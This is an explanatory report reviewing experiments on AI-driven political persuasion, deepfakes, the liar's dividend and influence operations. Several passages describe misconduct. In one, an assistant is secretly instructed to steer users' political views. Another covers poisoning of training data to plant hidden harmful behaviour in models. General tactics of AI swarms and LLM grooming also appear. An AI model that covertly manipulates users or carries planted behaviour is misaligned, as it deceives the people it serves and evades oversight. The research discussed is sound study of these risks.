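Jacobs-Harukawa argues that an effect of this size could have changed the result in Arizona, where 35.1 per cent of voters were registered as unaligned and Biden won by 0.3 points. Multiplying 7.1 by 35.1 per cent gives 2.5 points, far more than the margin, but this assumes that every unaligned voter in the state watches a matched advert and that the effect lasts until they vote. The finding is also fragile because it rests on two significant results out of nine (three outcomes in three groups), and the one for voting weakens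 to p = 0.08 under a different statistical model. The comparison with a random advert favoured tailoring too, since a campaign that didn't tailor its adverts would at least show everyone its best one.

### A deepfake aimed at Christians

Dobber, Metoui and colleagues (2020), in *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?*, ran an early direct test of tailoring with a deepfake. They trained software on about 25 hours of video and 12 hours of audio of a leading politician from the CDA, the Dutch Christian Democrats. They used it to fake five seconds of a television interview in which he seemed to make light of the crucifixion. In October 2019 they showed either this clip or the original to 278 people, about half of them Christians.

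Everyone in the deepfake group saw the same video, and "microtargeted" meant only that the viewer was a Christian. The experiment therefore tested targeting rather than tailoring, by measuring whether a fake designed to offend Christians would do more damage among them.

People who saw the fake rated the politician slightly lower than those who saw the original (4.31 versus 4.62 out of 7), while ratings of his party did not differ significantly. The drop came mostly from non-religious viewers, who were not the joke's target. They rated him 4.15 instead of 4.62, while ratings from Christians as a group barely differed.

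Dobber and colleagues then looked at a narrower group, Christians who prayed at least once a week and had voted for the CDA in the past five years. In this group, people who saw the deepfake gave lower ratings to both the politician (4.72 compared with 5.43) and the party (6.07 out of 10 compared with 7.30). The evidence that targeting amplified the fake is this comparison of 14 people with 10.

The paper's supplementary tables show that the result depends on that choice of group. Neither frequent prayer nor a past vote for the CDA made a significant difference to either rating on its own, but the two combined did. The tables contain twelve comparisons, and twelve independent tests at the usual 5 per cent standard have a 46 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The p-values also match one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the expected direction. A two-sided test would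 give about 0.08 for the politician, which is not significant, and about 0.03 for the party.

The researchers measured attitudes only after the video, so the ten people who saw the original may have liked the party more to begin with. The published averages imply that the other CDA voters who saw the original rated the party about 6.2, a point lower than those ten. The other CDA voters who saw the deepfake rated the party slightly higher, at about 6.4. In samples this small, chance tends to produce differences that change direction between neighbouring groups.

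Dobber and colleagues were cautious themselves, and wrote that people should worry more about deepfakes in general than about microtargeted ones.

### What a personal profile adds to an argument

The largest experiments used text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which tried to move them towards a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

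Some of the models received information about the person. In one version, this was the participant's starting opinion and the reasons they gave for it. In others, the researchers trained a model on past conversations together with nine personal details, such as age, gender and party, or had a second model use such data to choose the reply most likely to persuade. Conversations without this information moved people 8.5 points on average. The information added an average of 0.43 points, and no version added more than one point.

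Tailoring a message to its audience increases its effect by about 5 per cent, so an operator could get about the same total effect by showing a generic message to 5 per cent more people. Since AI makes tailoring almost free, an operator might as well do it, but a gain this small can't make a weak campaign strong.

Other changes increased persuasion much more than tailoring did. The researchers trained a model to predict how far each possible reply would shift the person's opinion. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, which made it as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The paper reports gains of up to 51 per cent from this kind of training.

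The model's instructions also mattered. A model told to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.34 points, while one told to provide facts and evidence moved them 10.60, or 27 per cent more. Across the instructions tested, each additional factual claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, so a personal profile had about the same effect as one or two extra facts. Some psychological strategies did worse than the plain instruction, including moral reframing, a form of tailoring that puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values.

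The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which is a problem for an honest campaign but not for a propagandist.

The gain from facts does not hold for every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instruction to four newer models and found no overall benefit. Three became slightly more persuasive, but GPT-4.1 became about a quarter less persuasive.

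These results may understate what tailoring can do for a post or an advert. In a conversation, even a model without a profile adapts to what the person writes, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured what a profile adds to an exchange that is already partly tailored. They also gave some people a fixed 200-word message, which moved opinions by 6 to 7 points. Conversation moved them another 3 to 3.6 points. Some of the difference may come from answering the person's own objections, and some from having time to make more arguments.

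### Why some studies report larger gains

In an online debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025), GPT-4 with personal information about its opponents had 81.2 per cent higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information. This figure combines the effects of replacing a person with GPT-4 and giving GPT-4 the information, so it can't show how much the information contributed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) wrongly attributes the whole increase to personal information. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 with demographic information beat a human opponent in roughly two thirds of debates. That is consistent with the 81.2 per cent figure, because odds 81.2 per cent better than even are 1.812 to 1, or a 64 per cent chance.

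*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Results varied widely between studies, and the model, the topic and the format (a conversation or a single message) together accounted for most of the variation. That explanation is tentative because it rests on only 12 estimates.

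Meguellati and colleagues also ran two experiments on adverts. In the first, a model and human experts wrote adverts tailored to one of two personality traits, openness or neuroticism. The 400 participants preferred the AI versions 51.1 per cent of the time, effectively a tie. In the second, with 800 participants, the adverts used general appeals such as authority and scarcity, and participants preferred the AI versions 59.1 per cent of the time. AI therefore did better than people at untailored adverts but not at tailored ones. Both experiments measured which advert people preferred, not what they would buy or believe.

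*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) reports a cleaner test in two experiments on charity appeals. Each participant read six posts of up to 280 characters and could give away any part of a 10-cent bonus. Some posts were generic, some addressed the participant's age group, sex, politics and religiosity, and some addressed someone with the opposite profile. For an older, right-wing, religious man, the opposite profile was a young, left-wing, non-religious woman.

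In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642 people, tailored posts received 13.7 per cent of the bonus and generic posts 11.1 per cent, a difference of about a quarter of a cent per post.

Posts with the wrong profile could backfire. In the first experiment, people liked AI-written posts for the opposite profile clearly less than generic ones. An operator who guesses somebody's profile correctly with probability c, gains G from a correct match and loses L from a wrong one should tailor only if

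c > L / (G + L)

In the first experiment, a correct guess about the audience raised likes on the AI-written posts by about 0.04 standard deviations, and a wrong guess lowered them by about 0.32. Tailoring would therefore increase likes on average only if at least 89 per cent of guesses were right. In the second experiment, wrong guesses barely reduced donations, so tailoring would help at almost any level of accuracy. These losses are for getting all four traits wrong, and real mistakes are usually milder. The two results lead to opposite conclusions about tailoring with unreliable data, but both suggest that accurate data matters more to a tailored campaign than skilful writing does.

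| Study | Format | What the writer knew | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation | Opinions, sometimes personal details | The same without the data | 0.43 points on top of 8.5 |
| Salvi and colleagues | Debate | Demographic details | A human opponent | AI ahead in about 64% of debates |
| Meguellati and colleagues, first experiment | Advert | A personality trait | Human adverts for the same trait | 51.1% to 48.9% |
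| Caffier and colleagues, first experiment | Short post | Four traits | A generic post | No gain in donations |
| Caffier and colleagues, second experiment | Short post | Four traits | A generic post | 13.7% of the bonus to 11.1% |

Only the experiments that compare a tailored message with an untailored one isolate the effect of tailoring, and they found a small gain or none. The relative gain was larger for short posts in Caffier and colleagues' second experiment. This may be because a writer with 280 characters has to choose one argument and a profile of the reader helps with that choice, while a model in a long conversation can use all its arguments.

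These studies tested policy arguments, and nobody in them impersonated someone the reader trusted. A criminal who phones an employee in the boss's cloned voice tailors the speaker as well as the message, and the studies can't show how much that adds.

### Does video add anything?

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, by Barari, Lucas and Munger, found that deepfake video was about as deceptive as fake audio or text, even though video looks more like direct evidence. In autumn 2020, 5,724 Americans scrolled through a news feed, where some of them saw an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, then a recent presidential candidate, as a deepfake video, an audio clip or text. The video deceived 42 per cent of those who saw it, the audio 44 per cent and the text 42 per cent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than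 other fake news, research finds*. The video made people feel no worse about Warren than an ordinary attack advert did.

In a second task, the same people tried to pick out deepfakes among real news clips. Only 21 per cent recognised a fake in which Hillary Clinton made an unremarkable point about a tax plan, but 89 per cent recognised one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. This is a problem for propagandists, because the fakes that people believe most easily would do the least damage.

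People were also more likely to doubt a scandal that made their own party look bad. In the Dutch experiment, past CDA voters barely reacted to the fake, while others rated the politician lower. So a fake works best on people who already dislike its victim, few of whom would have voted for the victim anyway. The best audience would be undecided voters, as in Jacobs-Harukawa's results, but they are harder to identify from data than partisans.

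In *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, Dan (2025) reached a different conclusion about text. In an experiment with 2,085 people, fake videos that suggested a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation and reduced support for the politician, while text-only fakes did not. It made no difference whether the videos were made with AI or ordinary editing. A journalist's fact-check greatly reduced the damage and sometimes removed it.

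The two studies disagree about text partly because they measured different things. The Warren experiment measured the share of people who were fooled, which was 42 per cent for both text and video, while Dan found damage to attitudes and voting intentions. Warren was also a national figure, and most Americans had already made up their minds about her. But neither study found that deepfakes worked better than conventional editing, so if video does more harm than text, a shallow fake would do that harm too.

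Deepfakes may be better than text at planting false memories. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* describes an experiment in which 6 per cent of participants falsely remembered an invented event after reading about it, compared with 14 per cent after a homemade audio or video deepfake and 25 per cent after one from a paid service. Among these studies, this is the best evidence that higher production quality makes a fake more effective. But the deepfakes had only a modest effect on political attitudes, and no effect for one of the two stories.

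Recognising a fake may not fully protect people from it. Another experiment, conducted in 2021 with over 3,000 American and Dutch adults, included a fake speech in which Nancy Pelosi seemed to sympathise with the Capitol rioters. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* reports that such videos hurt a politician's standing even among viewers who realised they were fake. This is another reason an operator might not bother to make a fake more realistic.

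### What it costs to change a mind

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, combined persuasion and reach in one figure:

cost per vote = cost of one exposure / share of exposed people won over

A "vote" in this calculation is one more person who supports a policy a month or so later, not an actual ballot.

Researchers first ran two experiments with 10,417 people. In one, some participants chatted with an AI that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents, while others watched a video of a teacher making the case. Both raised support by about 13 points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher a month later. It made no difference whether the chatbot called itself an AI or a human. In the other experiment, which covered three issues,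 real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds were about as persuasive as a newer AI model.

The researchers then worked out what it would cost to get people to watch the advert or talk to the chatbot. For the advert, they used campaign professionals' figure of $50 per thousand YouTube views. For the chatbot, they bought Meta adverts inviting people to talk to it, tried again with an offer of $1, and also priced a panel of paid survey-takers.

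| Method | Cost of one exposure | Assumed effect | Cost per vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through Meta adverts offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through a paid survey panel | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The chatbot looks cheaper because of the column of assumed effects. Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts how much of an advert's effect in a survey would survive in real life, where people ignore adverts. The median answer was 14 per cent, and the lowest was 1 per cent. The researchers used 1 per cent for the advert, since field studies often find very small effects, but they did not reduce the chatbot's 5-point effect.

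If a share d of the advert's effect survives, the advert costs 1/d dollars per vote, which is $100 at 1 per cent and about $7 at the median of 14 per cent. The chatbot is cheaper only if less than about 2 per cent of the advert's effect survives. If both methods lost the same share of their effect, the chatbot would cost 48 to 74 times as much per vote, whatever that share was.

The chatbot arguably deserves a more favorable judgment, because people typing replies pay more attention than people waiting for a YouTube video to start. But the researchers found that people from the paid panel engaged more readily than people recruited through Meta, so the 5-point figure may be too high for the general public. They acknowledge both problems.

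Newer models narrow the gap in cost per vote between chatbots and campaign adverts. In the 2026 benchmark, Chen, Kalla and Le found that conversations with the models raised support on the immigration question by an average of 20 points, compared with 13.5 for an advert. On the minimum wage, the models raised support by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advert. If a chatbot were 50 per cent more persuasive than the 2025 calculation assumed, its cost per vote would fall to between $32 and $49, still several times the $7 for an advert that keeps 14 per cent of its effect.

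### Fewer than one person in a hundred

The more serious problem for a mass campaign is that few people agree to talk to the chatbot. Meta showed 8,253 people the advert offering $1. Of these, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 (0.9 per cent) wrote at least two.

Chen and colleagues calculated that showing the same advert to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes, or one vote for every 2,300 people who saw it. At the trial's prices the campaign would cost about $4.2 million, or $74 a vote. (The $53 in the table includes people who wrote only one message.) The estimate may be optimistic, since people tend to respond more readily to a university than to an unknown sponsor. The paid panel has only about 110,000 active American users, enough for some 5,500 votes.

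Generating a conversation cost about five cents of the $3.68, so free AI would lower the cost per vote by only $1. A model could argue with millions of voters at once, but few voters want to argue with it. The same limit applies to tailoring, because a chatbot can't use information about someone who never replies.

An operator could try to avoid asking for consent by having an AI swarm reply to people under posts they are already reading. The finding that it makes no difference whether a chatbot calls itself human suggests that these replies would be just as persuasive coming from a machine. But they would be much shorter than the conversations in these experiments, and people could scroll past them. None of these studies measured the effect of such replies on a real platform.

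### Persuasion inside a chatbot people already use

The company behind a popular chatbot already has many users, and it could secretly instruct its model to promote an opinion to them. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own assistant and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. Kalla also worked on both the cost and benchmark papers, so these studies share some of their methods. Participants who already used AI could bring a summary of their preferences from their usual chatbot, and everyone had four weeks to get used to the new one.

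For the next eight weeks, some participants used an assistant with hidden instructions to argue against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, but only when the conversation offered a natural opening. Other participants used an ordinary assistant, and some of these had one openly persuasive chat on the subject at the end.

The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved people by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On whether to support a payment of $1,500 a month, the hidden version changed the minds of about 1 person in 100, and the open one changed 21 in 100. The hidden version's effect on that question was too small to distinguish from zero.

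Most of the planned hidden persuasion did not take place. The researchers had picked a subject that comes up easily in talk about money and jobs, but the assistant raised it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, a third of the participants had come across it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40 per cent of the group still never encountered it.

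Low exposure was only part of the reason. Among people who did hear the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's. Passing remarks gave them less of the argument, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation compared with 212 in the open chat. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard the argument more than twice as often but were no more persuaded by it.

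The instructions were deliberately restrained, and a company could push harder. But even these instructions made people more likely to say the assistant seemed biased and was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it. Participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week, which probably increased their exposure, and they knew they were in a study, which may have made them more wary.

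A chatbot has its best chance of persuading users when they bring up politics themselves, and they rarely do. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that elections or voting came up in about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterms. Requests for advice on how to vote made up about 0.01 per cent. The people who start such conversations are probably the most interested in politics, and their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

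## When does harm to many individuals become harm to a society?

The persuasion experiments measured how a message affects the person who receives it, and tailored or hidden messages usually had little effect. But some of the worry about synthetic media is about things people share, such as the ability to treat a recording as evidence, a sense of what other people think, and confidence that an election was fair. An operator could damage these without convincing many people of any particular lie.

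### Harm that adds up and harm to something shared

Some harm is just the sum of separate injuries. If N people see a fake, a share s of them fall for it, and each victim loses L on average, the total is

N × s × L

Some harms, such as those from scam adverts, grow roughly in proportion to the number of victims. Ferrara recounts another example, a fraud in Hong Kong in early 2024. Criminals used public recordings of an employee's senior colleagues to fake a video meeting, and the employee transferred large sums to several accounts. Robbing a second such company would have roughly doubled the loss.

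The fraud also made more work for companies that nobody attacked. Their staff can no longer rely on a familiar face in a video call, so they have to confirm instructions in some other way. Ferrara calls this extra effort an "epistemic tax". It harms something shared, because even people who have never encountered a fake are worse off.

Recordings lose value as evidence in the same way. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a politician made a certain remark, then sees a video of it. If the politician did say it, there was a 50 per cent chance that a video would appear. If not, a video could appear only if somebody faked it, which has probability f. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the remark was real is now

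(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × f)

When fakes are hard to make and f is one in a thousand, the viewer can be 98 per cent sure. When fakes are easy to make and f is one in twenty, the viewer can be only 53 per cent sure. The viewer's confidence falls because they know deepfakes are easy to make, even though nobody has deceived them and they may never have seen one.

Ferrara describes two ways a society can go wrong as verification gets harder. People may believe convincing fabrications, or they may believe nothing, including true evidence. The viewer in the example has moved towards the second error by reasoning correctly, so telling people to be less cynical won't solve the problem.

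### Synthetic consensus

People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Schroeder and colleagues argue that operators of fake accounts can exploit this by planting the same view in groups that normally disagree, so that it appears to have support across party lines. The accounts don't need good arguments as long as they look numerous and unconnected.

Independence matters because a crowd's average judgement can beat an expert's only if its members make different mistakes. If the errors of n people have a correlation of ρ with one another, their combined opinion is worth that of

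n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. A hundred opinions with no correlation count as a hundred. With a correlation of 0.1, they count as about nine, and a hundred accounts that repeat one operator's opinion count as one. A reader who can't see the connection will still count a hundred, and may pass the opinion on to others.

No study described so far has measured whether a real network of AI accounts changed what people believe about their neighbours' opinions. Olejnik and colleagues measured such shifts only in simulated people. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms in their article "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms rank posts and sell advertising. They also think people may protect themselves by moving to smaller communities and relying more on verified outlets.

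The main objection is that a fake crowd can't mislead people who never come across it. Cyborg propaganda, in which human supporters post machine-written messages, partly avoids this problem because the supporters' friends will see the posts.

### Different groups, different stories

Schroeder and colleagues also expect operators to give each community a different misleading version of events, tailored to its language and grievances, to keep the groups from finding common ground. Ferrara adds that a correction may never reach the people who saw the false claim. In a dispute, each side could fabricate convincing documents to support its account.

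Most of the evidence for this route, such as the Sophos demonstration with invented voters, shows what the technology can do. The scammers who used deepfakes of both Trump and Bernie Sanders made much the same false offer to everyone, and none of the campaigns described so far supplied several groups with contradictory stories for months.

Such a campaign would make it harder to reach people, because an operator who wants to create five separate realities has to find and keep five audiences. It is more plausible for groups that have already abandoned mainstream news. An operator could give them apparent proof of what they already believe, which would change few opinions but make arguments harder to settle.

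### The liar's dividend

If everyone knows that fakes exist, a politician caught on tape can say the tape is fake. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend."

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested the tactic of dismissing true stories as fake in five experiments with 15,287 American adults in 2021 and 2022. Most participants read about a real incident in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. In two of the experiments, some watched a video of the incident instead. The researchers then showed some participants an invented statement in which the politician called the story fake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and another blamed political opponents to rally supporters.

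The table gives the change in support for the politician, in standard deviations, compared with saying nothing.

| Politician's claim | Scandal in text, 2021 | Scandal in text, 2022 | Scandal on video, 2021 | Scandal on video, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can know what is true | +0.19 | +0.24 | No significant gain | No significant gain |
| Opponents are behind it | +0.15 | +0.21 | No significant gain | +0.14 |

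In the 2021 experiment, about 44 per cent of those who read only the story said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read the politician's false claim that the story was misinformation. These false claims also worked better than an apology.

These gains are large for one short statement, but their cause is unclear. Participants who became more supportive were not consistently less likely to believe the story. Some may have liked a politician who fought back, or wanted an excuse to stay loyal. Trust in the media generally did not fall, so the experiments show a politician escaping blame but not a wider loss of confidence in the news. Calling a story fake worked at least as well as simply denying it, and politicians could deny stories long before deepfakes existed.

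The tactic mostly failed against video, which is reassuring, but the tests are old. The share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 per cent in February 2021 to 8 per cent in November 2022, and video generators have improved greatly since. If video persuaded people because they thought it was hard to fake, it probably now offers less protection against the tactic.

A Sudanese case shows what people relied on when a politician tried this outside an experiment. In July 2023 Mubarak Ardol claimed that a leaked recording of his conversation with other politicians was AI-generated, though investigations found it authentic. Mohamed (2026), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, classified 105 of the most-liked replies to Ardol's statement on X. About 91 per cent rejected his claim and 2 per cent accepted it. Many argued that AI could not yet produce overlapping voices,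 inside jokes and local slang, though that argument is weaker now than it was in 2023. Others said they had long known Ardol's character.

Mohamed also studied replies to a deepfake recording, posted in March 2024, in which Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to discuss an attack on civilians. About 82 per cent of 106 replies expressed distrust of the post. But only a tenth of the reasons Mohamed identified in those replies concerned AI, while 37 per cent concerned the person who posted the recording. Some people accepted the recording as real but still defended the general.

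These percentages describe the most popular replies on one platform, not Sudanese opinion, and "distrust" covered objections to the post's caption as well as to the recording. Still, people rejected both the false claim that a recording was AI-generated and the recording that really was, mainly because of what they thought of the people involved. On this evidence, the liar's dividend depends on having supporters who want to believe the denial, and Ardol had few among those who replied.

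Courts have a better defence, because they can examine witnesses and trace who handled a recording. Guy Reffitt's lawyer suggested that AI might have generated some of the evidence that Reffitt took a handgun to the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, but the jury convicted Reffitt.

### Do warnings about fakes lower trust in real news?

Most people hear about deepfakes far more often than they knowingly encounter one, so warnings might undermine trust more than the fakes do. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with 897 Canadian adults. Some watched a video about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation, others watched one about making art with these tools, and the rest formed a control group. Everyone then judged whether the events in eight news items, four genuine and four AI-made, had really happened.

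The disinformation video raised the odds of calling an item false by 16 per cent compared with the control group, an increase in probability of roughly four percentage points, for genuine news as well as fakes. Participants were barely better than chance at telling the two apart, averaging the equivalent of about 53 right answers in 100, and the video did not help them.

This supports the worry only weakly. The researchers found no statistically significant differences between the groups in people's overall tendency to answer "fake". They also could not distinguish the art video's effect from the disinformation video's.

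A larger experiment measured what people did as well as what they said. In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2026) worked with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and had 17,199 of its readers take one of two picture quizzes in early 2025. Readers who had to spot AI-generated images got 28 per cent of the answers right, compared with 88 per cent for those who had to say where real photographs had been taken.

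The readers who took the AI quiz became more worried about misinformation, by about 0.3 standard deviations. Their trust in every news outlet and platform in the survey, including the newspaper itself, fell slightly, by about 0.05 standard deviations overall. Yet they visited the newspaper's website 2.5 per cent more often over the next three days, and about a third fewer of them had cancelled their subscriptions five months later. Campante and colleagues explain this with a model. If fakes make all sources less reliable but harm a careful newspaper less than the others, the newspaper becomes more valuable to readers even as they trust it less.

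About 94 per cent of the participants already subscribed, and they rated their trust in the newspaper at 2.9 out of 3. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about people who already distrust the press, who may respond to the same worry by avoiding news. The newspaper also had an interest in the result, and one of its employees helped to write the study. In February 2026 a follow-up survey of a different sample of 1,683 people found no effect on concern about misinformation, so the worry may not last.

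How people learn about deepfakes seems to matter. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, tested five kinds of short training on 1,200 Americans, including written tips, examples of common flaws and a game. The training improved people's ability to tell real images from deepfakes by up to 13 percentage points without reducing their trust in real images. Tulin and colleagues' videos, like many news reports, gave a warning but no instructions. But lessons in spotting flaws stop being useful once image generators no longer make those flaws.

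An operator whose fakes fail can still benefit if warnings spread doubt. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome exposure because it spreads confusion. Eady and colleagues suggested much the same about the Russian campaign of 2016.

### Overloading the people who check

Newsrooms, election offices and fact-checkers have limited staff to verify claims for the public. Scala (2026), in *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, argues that a flood of varied material can overwhelm them, and that its purpose may be to degrade the information people rely on rather than to persuade anyone. The paper is conceptual and has no data on how often this happens.

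A small increase in volume can cause a long delay. If a team can check c claims a day and an average of a claims arrive, with random variation in both, a standard queueing formula gives the average time to clear a claim as

1 / (c − a) days

If a team can check ten claims a day, each claim takes half a day on average to be queued and checked when eight arrive daily, and two days when 9.5 arrive. If more than ten arrive daily, the backlog keeps growing. A false claim about polling stations may mislead voters during a two-day delay.

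Operation Overload's emails to journalists seem designed to waste their time in this way, but CheckFirst's count of the emails doesn't show how much other checking they displaced. Fact-checkers can reduce the burden by ignoring fakes that nobody has seen, and one debunking can deal with many versions of the same story. The overload is more serious when checkers can't tell quickly which claims matter, as in the first hours of an attack or a disputed vote count.

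### Driving people out of public life

Unlike propaganda, harassment needs to reach only one person. Schroeder and colleagues describe thousands of AI personas sending a politician, scientist or journalist abuse that looks spontaneous and adapts to the victim's replies. The victim may stop speaking in public before the platform works out that the accounts are connected. Other people are harmed too, because they lose a candidate or a source of information, and some may decide not to take the victim's place.

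Most of the limits on influence operations don't apply to harassment. The operator doesn't need to reach a large audience, rank highly or change anyone's opinion, and victims tend to read what people say about them. But the evidence that AI has increased harassment is thin. The Chinese operation in OpenAI's report did attack dissidents, but it relied on a large staff, so it is better evidence of states' interest in harassment than of what automation adds. Platforms can also hide messages from new or unknown accounts, although a politician who turns on such a filter will hear less from real voters too.

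Schroeder and colleagues mention a related danger. If bots are common, people can silence a genuine critic by calling them a bot.

### Fabricated text in the data that AI models learn from

The false accusation against James Talarico reached users through AI tools that seem to have found it by searching the web. Fabricated text can also enter the data companies use to train their models, and a model may then repeat a claim without any search. Schroeder and colleagues call deliberate attempts to cause this "LLM grooming". Their main example is Pravda, a pro-Kremlin network that duplicates articles across hundreds of websites. The sites are awkward to use and attract few human visitors, which suggests that they are meant for the programs that collect text for AI companies.

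This harm would be shared unusually directly, since one model may answer questions for millions of people who never saw the propaganda. Kunst and colleagues cite two experiments suggesting that a small amount of bad training data can corrupt a model. In one, replacing 0.001 per cent of a model's medical training text with misinformation made its answers measurably more harmful, and standard tests did not detect the change. In the other, 25 to 100 poisoned examples in a set of 5,000 were enough to plant hidden harmful behaviour.

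A real operation could publish enough articles to account for 0.001 per cent of a training set. In a set of a trillion tokens, that is 10 million tokens, or ten thousand articles of a thousand tokens each. DCWeekly published more than twice that many in eight months.

But in both experiments, the researchers put the false text into the data themselves. An outside operator would have to get it past the developer's filters, which usually remove duplicates and low-quality pages, and Pravda's articles are both. The 5,000-example experiment concerns fine-tuning, a later stage of training for which developers choose the examples, so an outsider would have less chance of adding any. False claims about a heavily reported subject, such as who won an election, would also compete with much accurate text. The danger is greatest for obscure subjects and for languages with little written material online.

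### Where few people are online

Most of this evidence comes from rich countries. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) examines the danger in Africa, mainly through Mali and Ethiopia. The researchers find no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale anywhere, and they expect campaigns that combine people and AI to come first. People would choose the strategy and supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, and AI would translate the messages and produce them in large numbers and many variations.

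In 2025 about 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet, compared with 74 per cent worldwide. Radio was still the most common source of news in the 38 countries covered by a recent survey. A fake network can therefore reach fewer people directly, but the connected minority includes many of the journalists, officials, teachers and religious leaders who pass on news to everyone else. When a rumour passes from a phone to a radio programme, listeners cannot see the clues that might have shown where it came from, and an online correction may not reach them.

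Synthetic consensus is most plausible where regular polls and newspapers are scarce, and officials, election monitors and reporters use social media to find out what the public thinks. A campaign there doesn't have to fool the public, because these observers may mistake a few hundred fake accounts, or the opinions of the minority of people who are online, for the mood of the country.

In Mali, many domestic and foreign groups compete and few institutions filter what they publish, while Ethiopia's government is better able to organise its own online campaigns. Studies in both countries found that pressure and poor access to reliable sources can lead fact-checkers to avoid sensitive political claims, so the volume of content is only one way to overload them. The Africa paper is a forecast built on these cases and doesn't measure the effect of any AI campaign. Three of its contributors, Schroeder,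 Kunst and Olejnik, also worked on the earlier swarm research.

### Marks of origin

When people can't tell where a recording came from, one remedy is to attach signed metadata, a record of how somebody made the file and with what software. The main standard is C2PA. The software derives a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that nobody has altered the file since. The record is not included if someone takes a screenshot and shares that instead of the original file.

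A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, such as slight changes to pixels, that people don't notice but a detector can find. It usually survives copying better than metadata does. Ferrara warns that people can still remove or weaken watermarks, and that watermarking doesn't help with media from tools that don't use it.

A missing mark proves little about whether a clip is real. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 clips are AI-made and 90 of those carry a mark. Ten of the 910 unmarked clips are then AI-made, or about 1 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all clips. But those ten will include a disproportionate share of the deceptive clips, because people who want to deceive will choose tools that leave no mark. Viewers who have grown used to labels may also trust unmarked clips more than they did before.

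Marking real recordings would help more against the liar's dividend. A politician would find it hard to dismiss footage signed by the camera at filming and by the newsroom at publication. Leaks are harder to authenticate this way. The person who leaked the conversation between Ardol and the other politicians had good reason not to attach a record of the device, and a rule of trusting only signed recordings would help the people recorded in leaks.

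### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read. People and organisations that use it to make deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest, must disclose that the material is artificial, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The law does not require anyone to mark content that was already in circulation.

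Companies whose systems were on the market before August had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking. According to Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?*, this was the only extension for Article 50 in the amendments the EU adopted in June. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover (Faegre Drinker, 2026). The deadline is too recent to know how well companies have complied.

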